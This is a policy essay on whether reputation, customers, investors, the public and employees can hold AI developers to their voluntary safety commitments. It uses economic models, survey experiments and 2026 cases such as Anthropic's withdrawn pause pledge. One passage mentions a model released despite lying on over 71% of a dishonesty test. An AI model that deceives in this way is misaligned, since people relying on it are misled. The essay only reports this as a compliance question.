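By 2002 the industry had made the program stricter, replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that, according to a federal report, the research played a direct role in improving the program. He concluded that self-regulation works best when members face pressure from activists or the threat of regulation, and when third parties check what members do. The 2000 findings are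 therefore evidence against unenforced codes, not against industry codes in general.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's safety association, which had the backing of a federal regulator. The association twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

Chemical companies had to report the same measure of harm to the emissions inventory whether or not they belonged to the program. AI has no equivalent, and developers mostly choose their own tests, so nobody can yet compare developers with and without frameworks the way King and Lenox compared chemical plants.

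### A better floor for everyone

Defenders of frameworks can accept that universal adoption doesn't reveal which developers are careful and still want it because it can improve conduct. Suppose seven of ten developers are careless and would each release a model without testing whether it could help someone build a weapon. If a common standard makes all ten test, a listener would still see a 30% chance that any given developer is careful, but seven models that would have gone untested get tested.

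This is the best argument for universal frameworks, and it holds whether or not anyone is sincere, as long as developers do what the standard says. Responsible Care fell short on that condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there have been few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, and that no standardized external audits exist.

What a published framework reveals also depends on how much the law requires. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that California lets companies design their own risk management and gives the government power to check their claims. A company can therefore comply by following a weak framework that it wrote itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did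 became law.

In November 2026, California officials recommended that the state itself set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these recommendations are not law.

Enforcement could also make the contents of frameworks more informative again. If breaking a strict clause can lead to a fine, a developer that expects to break it has a reason to leave it out, while one that expects to keep it can include it at little risk. Voluntary frameworks lacked this difference in incentives. Under California's current law, however, even a careful developer may prefer vague wording, because any ambitious promise could expose it to a penalty if something goes wrong. A state baseline would limit this vagueness, but promises beyond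 it would still be voluntary.

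## Whether reputation can punish a broken promise

When a promise goes beyond what the law requires, no court will make a developer keep it. The developer may still keep it because it expects to need people's trust in the future. Economists have worked out how much temptation to break a promise this motive can overcome.

### How much temptation future trust can outweigh

Suppose being trusted is worth r a year to a developer, and breaking a promise would bring it a one-time gain of g. If it breaks the promise, others notice with probability q, and if they notice, they never trust it again. A payoff next year is worth d times the same payoff today, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1.

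The developer already has this year's trust, so only later years are at stake. They are worth r·d + r·d² + r·d³ and so on, which adds up to r·d/(1 − d). Breaking the promise loses all of that with probability q, so the developer keeps its word only if

g ≤ q × r × d/(1 − d).

With r = 1 and d = 0.9, a developer that knows others will notice a breach keeps its promise unless breaking it would gain more than nine times what a year of trust is worth. If others would notice only three breaches in ten, the limit falls to 2.7 times.

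*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) derives a condition under which reputation stops firms from promising high quality and secretly supplying low quality. It makes punishment as easy as possible by assuming that customers tell each other about any cheating and never forget it. Firms still cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because a firm that earns nothing extra on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave. Customers therefore have to pay a premium, which the firm would lose by cheating.

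So r is only the profit a developer would lose if people stopped trusting it. A customer who would stay anyway, because the model writes good code, adds nothing to r.

Managers may also leave before the punishment arrives, a problem the economist David Kreps addressed. In the trust game in his *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), a seller gets 1 by honoring a buyer's trust, 2 by abusing it and 0 if the buyer does not trust the seller. Abuse gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so the seller stays honest if d is at least ½. Kreps saw that the reputation can belong to the firm's name, which an owner can sell. An owner who plans to leave after one round will still honor trust if an untarnished name sells for more than the 1 that abuse would gain. An AI executive with shares is in a similar position if the buyers of those shares care whether the company keeps its promises.

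The gain from breaking a promise also varies from year to year. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) uses a model of lending to show that this variation makes trust harder to sustain, even if the average gain stays the same, because the borrower has to resist defaulting even in the year when it is most tempting. Suppose breaking a promise would gain a developer 1 in an ordinary year and 5 in the one year in ten when a rival is about to overtake it. The average gain of 1.4 is below the limit of 2.7, but 5 is above it, so the developer will break its promise in the first bad year. A pledge to pause matters mostly in bad years, so a long record of good conduct in easier years is weak evidence that a developer would keep the pledge.

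### Why belief in imminent transformative AI weakens reputation

Many people at frontier developers expect transformative AI within years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A developer that believes this may doubt that its current reputation will matter for long, because it might win so decisively that it no longer needs anyone's trust, or lose so badly that trust cannot help it.

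Suppose the developer sees a 20% chance each year that the game ends in one of these ways. A payoff next year then counts for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of one today. The largest temptation it will resist, with r = 1, becomes:

| | Others always notice (q = 1) | Others notice three breaches in ten (q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of an early end (d = 0.9) | 9 | 2.7 |
| 20% chance of an end each year (d = 0.72) | 2.57 | 0.77 |

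In the bottom right case, the developer would break its promise for a gain worth less than one year of trust. The same belief probably also raises g, because a few months' lead is worth much more to a company that thinks the race is nearly over.

A known end date weakens reputation even more. In the last year there is no future trust to lose, so a selfish developer breaks its promise. Everyone can foresee this, so the developer has no trust to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. In practice people often cooperate anyway, and Healy (2005) summarizes one explanation, from a 1982 paper by Kreps and others. If there is even a small chance that some players are honest by nature, selfish players will imitate them in the early rounds and stop near the end. A listener therefore has reason to worry about a developer that behaves well now and says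 that the decisive period is two years away.

Growth can strengthen the incentive to keep a promise. If the value of being trusted rises by 25% a year, it offsets the 20% yearly chance of an end, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The AI market has grown much faster than that. But growth helps only if the value of trust rises as fast as the gain from breaking the promise, and sales can grow for reasons unrelated to trust.

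Developers make some long-term plans. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that after 2030. This is some evidence against a very low d, though a company might want the computers regardless of how the race turns out.

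### What has to be true for reputation to work

Behind the formula are several conditions:

- People can agree on what counts as a breach, see it happen and attribute it to a particular developer.
- Somebody remembers it.
- Those who want to punish the developer have somewhere else to go.
- Their leaving hurts the developer.
- The developer cares enough about the future.

Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell which firm supplied a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, so no single firm has much reason to maintain quality. A legislature's response to broken promises can have a similar effect. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to every large developer, including any that had kept its word.

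The longer customers stay away after a broken promise, the more temptation a developer will resist. In the example with d = 0.9 and certain detection, the developer resists temptations up to 9 because the punishment never ends. If customers come back after one year, the limit is 0.9, and if they come back after two, it is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. But Cabral shows that permanent punishment can be a bad idea, because even an honest seller's product sometimes breaks, and if customers left forever each time, no seller would survive. The best response is to stay away just long enough to deter cheating. Outsiders often cannot tell a broken AI promise from a misunderstanding, which is a reason for some leniency, but leniency also makes breaking promises more tempting.

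Cabral notes that a seller who can easily start again under a new name escapes punishment altogether. OpenAI or Google could hardly do that, which makes a broken promise easier to punish.

### Whether outsiders can tell that a developer broke its word

The broadest check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors. They turned the commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company reports its safety evaluations. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. They did not use leaks or press reports.

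Scores ranged from OpenAI's 83% down to 13% for Apple, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

The scores measure what a diligent outsider could confirm, so a zero does not mean that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not proof that they were keeping the other seven commitments. Some of the points are also generous. Companies that make no images or sound got credit for labeling them, and Meta got credit for protecting children because of a partnership, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

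Reputation can punish a broken promise only if outsiders can tell that it was broken. Researchers who went through hundreds of documents could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. Two of them scored every question separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, partly because the promises were vague. If researchers cannot agree on whether a company did what it said, ordinary customers have little chance of finding out.

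All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only two, Google and Inflection, could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. The first companies to sign, which include most of the best-known developers, scored 69% on average, while the second group scored 45%. Reputation may explain part of this gap, since the public watches famous companies more closely. But the first group also had more time, and some promises were a poor fit for companies that mostly do not build models.

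The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them on its Watchtower dashboard. In February 2025 it reported that most of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul pledge, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met it, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several later cases that show different ways detection can fail.

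In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually definite rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Anyone could compare the two numbers, so this is about as visible as a breach gets, but the company still defended the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

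In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. The company's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both found the wording clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

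Outsiders could not establish whether Google had kept the promise in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. On February 12, 2026, the company released a new version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the release, Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

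These allegations come from a campaigning group that looks for failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often developers keep their promises. A handful of cases is also too few to support Gallagher's conclusion that commitments "seem to give way" whenever they conflict with a release. But no company admitted a breach in any of the three cases, so a customer who wanted to punish a breach would first have had to decide who was right. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's later allegation that OpenAI broke the California law. OpenAI denies this, so customers would face the same problem there.

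Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing its pause pledge, so the change was easy to see. But the company changed the rule before the rule required a pause, so a reader could call the withdrawal either a broken promise or a permitted amendment. When a developer can amend a promise before having to act on it, others find it harder to agree that there is anything to punish.

A few small groups do most of the tracking of AI developers' promises. One of them, AI Lab Watch, keeps a public list of commitments. It argues that companies should announce their good plans and then show that they are carrying them out, because this earns them credit and makes them more likely to follow through. That is plausible, as long as someone later checks whether the companies kept the commitments on the list.

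### What customers did in February 2026

Two events in late February 2026 allow an unusual comparison. On the 24th, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. On the 27th, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work, in effect replacing Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms.

Customers punished OpenAI within a day for accepting a Pentagon contract. The app tracker Sensor Tower (2026) found that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. Downloads fell by 13%, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775%, and that by Monday Claude was the most popular app on American phones. Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement, and said it would amend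 the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens.

So customers can notice something they dislike, move to a rival and get a concession within days. But OpenAI had not broken a promise in its safety framework. Users were reacting to a widely reported military contract, and the company they moved to had withdrawn the industry's best-known safety promise three days before they began switching. Most of them either had not heard about the withdrawal or cared more about surveillance and weapons, so for them its q or r was close to zero.

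The size of the punishment is hard to judge from a fourfold rise in uninstalls without knowing the usual number of uninstalls. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* put ChatGPT's mobile users at 250.5 million a day even after the backlash.

Anthropic's sales show no sign of punishment. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $14 billion in February and $47 billion by May, according to Particle News. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that it reached $81 billion by the end of October, with $10 billion of that coming in October alone, and that 11,900 customers were paying more than $100,000 a year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026).

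These figures rule out a punishment large enough to stand out against Anthropic's growth, but they cannot show that dropping the pledge did the company no harm. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms won it customers in the same week, its models improved, and companies everywhere were buying more AI. If the reversal had lost Anthropic a tenth of its sales, its October run rate of $81 billion would otherwise have been $90 billion, and no outsider could have detected the loss.

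Losing customers might also have hurt Anthropic less than usual. Particle News reports that demand had strained the company's supply of computing power. A company that cannot serve everyone who wants to buy can replace a customer who leaves in protest with one who is waiting.

A customer who cared about the pledge also had no obviously better supplier. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the leading developers had all weakened their promises to pause, but still ranked Anthropic first. Axios reported overall grades of C+ for Anthropic and C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Switching suppliers does little to punish a broken promise if every supplier has weakened its own.

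### What investors did

Investors can punish a company's managers through the share price, as in Kreps's account of the value of a name. About three months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, investors put $65 billion into the company at a valuation of about $965 billion. Sales growth easily explains the investment, so we can conclude only that the reversal did not scare them away.

Anthropic names both the Pentagon dispute and Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its planned share listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is weak evidence that the company sees its reputation as something it could lose, since companies put almost every risk they can think of into such lists.

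An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that safety was central to Anthropic's brand and that investors should look for serious incidents. The analyst also advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. An investor who follows this advice might sell after a serious incident or when the company keeps an expensive promise. In the formula, that investor adds to both g and r.

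Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in a July 2024 article, which Gallagher quotes, that companies would discard safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduce returns. Anthropic's spending plans have since made this pressure clearer. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its run rate in October. A long pause in developing new models would threaten the growth it needs to pay for these commitments.

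Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow down on its own. If he read it correctly, the prospectus is stronger evidence than the usual corporate statement, because a prospectus is supposed to warn investors about anything that could reduce profits. A company that seriously expected to make large sacrifices would have a reason to say so there.

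### The case for a few attentive judges

Defenders of reputation can reply that an AI company's reputation matters most among large customers, governments and business partners, rather than the general public. Most people do not read safety frameworks, but a bank that spends millions on AI can hire someone who does, and governments have their own experts. Cloud companies and other partners also have reasons to know whom they are dealing with.

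A small attentive group can make a large difference. Suppose r = 1, d = 0.9, and ordinary customers notice one breach in ten. If they were the only audience, the developer would resist temptations up to 0.9. Now suppose 40% of the value of trust comes from large buyers who notice every breach. The expected share of that value lost after a breach rises from 0.1 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the developer would resist temptations up to 4.14.

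Watchdogs also do some of the reading for everyone else. Google told the Midas Project about its additional evaluations only after the group had asked twice. The result was small, but this kind of pressure makes a breach harder to hide. Wildeford's argument that a public promise puts a reputation at stake depends on somebody doing this checking.

Attentive buyers may not mind the breach, which weakens the argument. In Klein and Leffler's model, the customer who punishes the firm is the one who received the bad product. But a bank whose AI supplier breaks a promise to pause gets a stronger model sooner, and if something goes wrong, most of the harm may fall on people who bought nothing from the supplier. Large buyers should therefore be good at enforcing promises to keep their data private or to make a model resistant to hidden instructions, but much worse at enforcing promises to hold a model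 back.

Of all buyers, governments have the best reason to care about harm to everyone else, and they can also refuse contracts, open investigations and write laws. But they may want something different from what the developer promised. In February 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for holding to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic got relief six months later, when a federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the government's supply-chain label for the company was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A developer deciding whether to keep a costly promise therefore has to consider whether its most powerful customer would reward or punish it for doing so.

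## Whether the public punishes a company for backing down

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether voters punish leaders who break their word. James Fearon's 1994 article *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* started the debate. He modeled a crisis between two states in which each leader decides, at every moment, whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses support, and this loss, called an audience cost, grows as the public confrontation goes on.

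Fearon distinguished audience costs from the loss of conceding the issue itself, which a leader suffers with or without a threat. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, explain that audience costs have two effects in his theory. They make threats informative, because a leader who doesn't mean to fight has reason not to threaten. They can also make retreat so unpopular that fighting becomes the leader's better choice. This is a case of tied hands, with the public imposing the penalty.

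The same distinction matters for a developer. Suppose it would lose 10 by pausing work on a dangerous model, and would lose 6 from public anger if it carried on, even if it had never promised anything. A pledge to pause changes its decision only if breaking the pledge would add more than 4 to that loss. If the extra anger adds 2, the developer carries on and loses 8. If it adds 5, the developer would lose 11 by carrying on, so it pauses. Public anger therefore makes the pledge credible only if enough of it comes from the broken promise.

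### Measuring the penalty

Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises because leaders avoid threats they would be punished for abandoning. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, instead used survey experiments in which Americans read about a country invading its neighbor. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The United States doesn't fight in either version, so the audience cost is approval of the president who never threatened minus approval of the one who threatened and retreated. Tomz estimated it at about 16 percentage points, and it was larger when the president had escalated further.

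According to *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found a penalty of about 22 points for backing down in a similar experiment in 2012. They also found that a president who backed down citing new information had 39% approval, compared with 33% for one who had never made a threat, a difference that could be due to chance.

The presidents in these studies had promised to act, whereas a developer that pledges to pause promises to hold back. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested both kinds of promise in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, with 2,226 Americans recruited online in 2014. About 370 people read each version.

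| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for dropping a threat and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. The second case is closer to a broken pause pledge, but its estimate is less certain, with a margin of error running from 4 to 19 points. A 2021 replication by other researchers, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), again found a penalty for dropping a threat but none for breaking a promise to stay out.

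Levy and colleagues suggest that people may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". In their study, the threat had a specific trigger but the promise did not. If that explains the gap in penalties, the public should punish a company more for breaking a pledge with a definite trigger, such as Anthropic's in 2023, than for breaking a vague one, but they did not test this.

A president who dropped a threat and cited new information was 14 points more popular than one who had never made a threat. When a president broke a promise to stay out, this excuse cut the penalty from 12 points to 2, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the excuse was a strong one, because participants read that the new information showed the reversal to be in the country's interest and that military experts agreed.

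### Disliking the broken promise or disliking the decision

The standard comparison between a president who makes an empty threat and one who stays out is flawed because the first president has both made a threat and broken a promise. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two effects and found that some of the disapproval is a "belligerence cost", meaning that people dislike the threat itself. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that this varies a good deal with who the leader's supporters are.

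Chaudoin recruited about 3,500 Americans online and told them about a president who restricted imports of European metal brackets to save jobs at a fictional company. Some participants also read that the restrictions violated free trade agreements. Approval was 10.8 points lower among them (58.0%) than among people who read no argument against the restrictions (68.8%).

He then divided people by their views on trade:

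| View on free trade | Approval, no counterargument | Approval, told of the broken agreement | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 57.6% | 52.4% | 5.2 |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | 6.3 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 |

Chaudoin concluded that a broken promise mostly affects people who have no firm view of the policy, but the table supports this less well than he suggests. The 14-point fall narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and it was not clearly larger than the fall among people who read an argument with no specific content. His reported p-values imply that the difference between the 14.0 and the 5.2 is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

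A follow-up experiment gives his conclusion better support. Some participants first answered questions that led them to think of trade as a threat to American jobs. Learning of the broken agreement lowered their approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 points among people who had not answered those questions. In the main experiment, people's views on trade also explained about 11 times as much of the variation in approval as the arguments they had read.

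*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos 2019) argues that people mainly punish leaders who look incompetent. In Nomikos's experiments with Nicholas Sambanis, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. But Levy and colleagues found that worries about whether anyone would believe future American promises explained more than competence did. The two teams designed their scenarios differently, and I don't think the disagreement is settled.

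Nomikos found that Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, even though those leaders had not harmed America's reputation. This mildly supports applying the theory to companies, because it suggests that people dislike inconsistency in general and may well dislike it in a company. But their disapproval could also be little more than a reaction to a survey that showed them a contradiction.

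### Looking for audience costs in history

Snyder and Borghard examined international crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found very little evidence that audience costs had mattered. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a secondary role in a few crises, where the public had wanted a hard line before the leader promised one. In those cases it is hard to tell whether people were angry that the leader broke a promise or that they didn't get the policy they wanted.

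They also found that leaders rarely make promises clear enough to break. Leaders prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", and if they want to back down, they can say that the threat didn't cover what the other side did. xAI and OpenAI used the same defense when critics accused them of breaking their frameworks.

Defenders of the theory reply that it predicts the missing cases. If leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, historians will rarely see anyone punished for abandoning one. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015) used a statistical model to estimate both the costs leaders incurred and those they avoided. It found that audience costs exist under various kinds of government and are larger in democracies. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the doubts about the theory but argue that case studies are much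 worse at detecting audience costs than the critics believe. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, answered a similar critique by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, saying that the critique ignored how far the theory had developed since 1994 and that many of its cases were unpersuasive.

The defenders are right that an absence of punished leaders proves little, since leaders who expect punishment avoid backing down. But by the same reasoning, Anthropic's reversal is evidence against the hope that audience costs will restrain AI companies. Anthropic made an unusually definite promise and then publicly withdrew it, which it probably would not have done if it had expected the public's reaction to hurt it more than keeping the promise would.

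### From voters to customers

The public has weaker ways to punish a company than voters have to punish a leader. A voter gives up almost nothing by voting against a leader, and an election can remove the leader. Customers can only take their own business elsewhere, and many would lose something by switching. A firm that has built its software around one model has to test and partly rewrite that software to use another. Someone who chats with an assistant can switch in minutes, but may lose saved conversations and familiar habits.

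Opposition parties also help voters notice when a leader breaks a promise, because they gain by publicizing it. Fearon's theory relies partly on opponents doing this. An AI company's rivals could publicize its broken promises too, but they have little reason to draw attention to pledges when they have weakened their own.

Everyone in the experiments learns about the broken promise, so the results don't show how many users would hear about one in practice. Suppose that breaking a pledge lowers a developer's approval by 12 points among people who know about it. If one user in twenty hears the news, and one in ten of those who turn against the company leaves, the developer loses 0.12 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0006 of its users, or six in every 10,000. Only the 12 points come from an experiment, but the two assumed numbers would have to be far higher for the loss to matter.

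Research on corporate hypocrisy suggests that people at least judge companies for inconsistency. In "Corporate Hypocrisy" (2009), the marketing researchers Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz showed consumers a company's statement of its social responsibility alongside a report of conduct that contradicted it. Consumers saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the bad conduct than when it came after, and some statements did more harm than good. The researchers also found that a company could reduce the damage by preparing people for bad news.

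A company makes a safety pledge before the conduct that might contradict it, and this order is worse for the company than the reverse. Anthropic had done a little to prepare people for changes by calling its first policy a "current best guess" and including a procedure for amendments.

Openness may reduce the penalty further. In "Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?" (2017), the psychologist Jillian Jordan and three colleagues argued that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal about how they behave. Participants did not think badly of someone who condemned a kind of conduct while admitting to it. The study was about individuals, but it suggests that the public will punish a company less for announcing that it is dropping a promise than for being caught breaking it. This rewards candor, which is good, but it also makes pledges easier to abandon.

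Both hypocrisy studies measured opinions rather than purchases, and neither involved an AI company.

### The reaction to Anthropic's reversal

The people who objected most visibly in February 2026 already followed AI safety closely. The arguments described earlier took place mainly on LessWrong, on Mowshowitz's blog and among policy researchers. The general public showed little sign of noticing.

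If Chaudoin is right, this split makes public punishment less likely. Most people probably have no firm view on when an AI company should stop training a model, so a broken promise should sway them most, but few of them heard about it. The people who did hear mostly had firm views already and would be expected to judge the decision on its merits.

Williams and Freund did roughly that when they came to favor the change. Mowshowitz and Habryka fit the pattern less well, since both objected to the broken promise itself. Reliance may explain part of this. Chaudoin mentions that people may resent a broken commitment more if they planned around it, which is close to Mowshowitz's complaint.

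Anthropic's reasons were weaker than the excuse in the experiments. The president cited new information, which participants had no cause to doubt because it was part of the story. Anthropic's main reason was competition, which it had foreseen in 2023, and readers had to rely largely on the company's own judgment that pausing alone would make the world less safe. Judging by the experiments, these reasons should have softened the reaction without removing it. The few critics named here reacted roughly this way, but people who publish their opinions are not a representative sample of the public.

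Excuses are a bigger problem for audience costs than the public's inattention. A developer can nearly always claim, without penalty, that its rivals are about to overtake it. If that excuse works as well as the president's did, a careless developer can make a pledge knowing that it can later drop it and lose little approval. Press attention would not fix this, because the public would still need someone it trusts to check whether an excuse is good or just convenient.

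### What opinion polls can and cannot show

Audience costs are the difference between how the public reacts to a company that promised and backed down and how it reacts to one that never promised. Advocates of stricter rules often cite polls showing that the public worries about AI, such as the Pew survey mentioned earlier, but these polls measure views about policy and provide little evidence of audience costs. If 70% of people would disapprove of a company releasing a dangerous model whether or not it had promised not to, the promise adds nothing to their disapproval.

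Polls can still show whether a promise matches what people want. Nomikos cites one in which only 12% of Americans supported a preemptive attack on Iran, and infers that voters would not punish a president who threatened Iran and then backed down. A worried public probably wants dangerous AI models held back, so a developer that broke a pledge to pause would be going against public wishes as well as its own word. Snyder and Borghard found slight evidence of audience costs only where the public already favored the promised policy, which makes such a pledge more likely to create them than an unpopular military threat.

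Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily with a survey. They could describe to respondents a developer that releases a model without adequate safeguards, and vary whether it had pledged not to and whether it blames its rivals. Comparing the groups would show how much disapproval the broken pledge adds and how much of that the excuse removes. Researchers should also ask paying customers whether they would cancel, and check a few months later whether they did.

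## Whether employees can hold a company to its promise

Employees can punish a developer in ways that customers cannot. They are more likely to know when it breaks a promise, and a good researcher is much harder to replace than a subscriber. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing something, which he called voice. A researcher who cares about safety can use both. She can turn down a job at a company whose promises she distrusts or, once employed, object to managers, tell outsiders or resign.

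### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it for some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

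Amodei has an interest in this account, since it supports his case that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer. He also calls the practice only "X", so readers cannot check the claim against an example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite X to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic. The rival would then get a false impression of how much X matters to recruits. A rival should take a candidate's refusal more seriously than the reason given for it, because turning down a better-paid offer means giving up money, while giving a reason is cheap talk.

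In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff through their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. This fits Amodei's account, but people also join companies that are growing quickly and whose shares may rise sharply. Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff without having made a pause pledge as famous as Anthropic's. The figures also predate the withdrawal of that pledge. A better test would compare job acceptances and resignations before and after the withdrawal, but companies rarely publish such numbers.

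Even if Amodei is right, the time-inconsistency problem arises again because recruits have the most power before they join. A promise helps the company hire them, but by the time the promise becomes hard to keep, leaving would mean giving up colleagues, projects and unvested shares.

### How many would have to leave

Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, each resignation costs it $10 million in delays and hiring, and breaking a promise would earn it $1 billion. The prospect of resignations will deter it only if it expects more than 100 researchers, or 10%, to leave.

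The share of researchers who quit depends on how many learn of the breach, how many of those object strongly and how many objectors are willing to leave. If half of the developer's 1,000 researchers learn of it, 40% of those object strongly and a quarter of the objectors quit, then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5% leave. The developer loses $500 million and is still better off breaking the promise. If all of them learned of it, 40% still objected strongly and half the objectors quit, 200 people would leave and the developer would lose $2 billion.

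More employees will learn of a breach if they can see more of the company's work and are allowed to discuss it with each other. Those who object are more likely to quit if they have somewhere better to go and others will leave with them. Someone who resigns alone gives up her job and probably changes nothing, so she may stay even if she would gladly have left with a hundred others. Each departure also harms the company more when people leave together, because fewer remain to train the replacements.

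Finally, the staff must be hard to replace. If each resignation cost the developer only $4 million, 250 people would have to leave before it lost as much as it gained.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff met nearly all of these conditions in November 2023. The board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Everyone knew what had happened, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Altman was back in five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

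The letter shows that AI researchers can overrule a company's board. But they used that power to reinstate a chief executive against the wishes of a board whose duty was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. The board had not accused Altman of breaking a particular safety promise, and it had explained its decision badly, so the staff were not knowingly defending a breach. Still, the directors were best placed to hold OpenAI to its promises, and afterwards any director would have known that the staff could reverse the firing of a chief executive.

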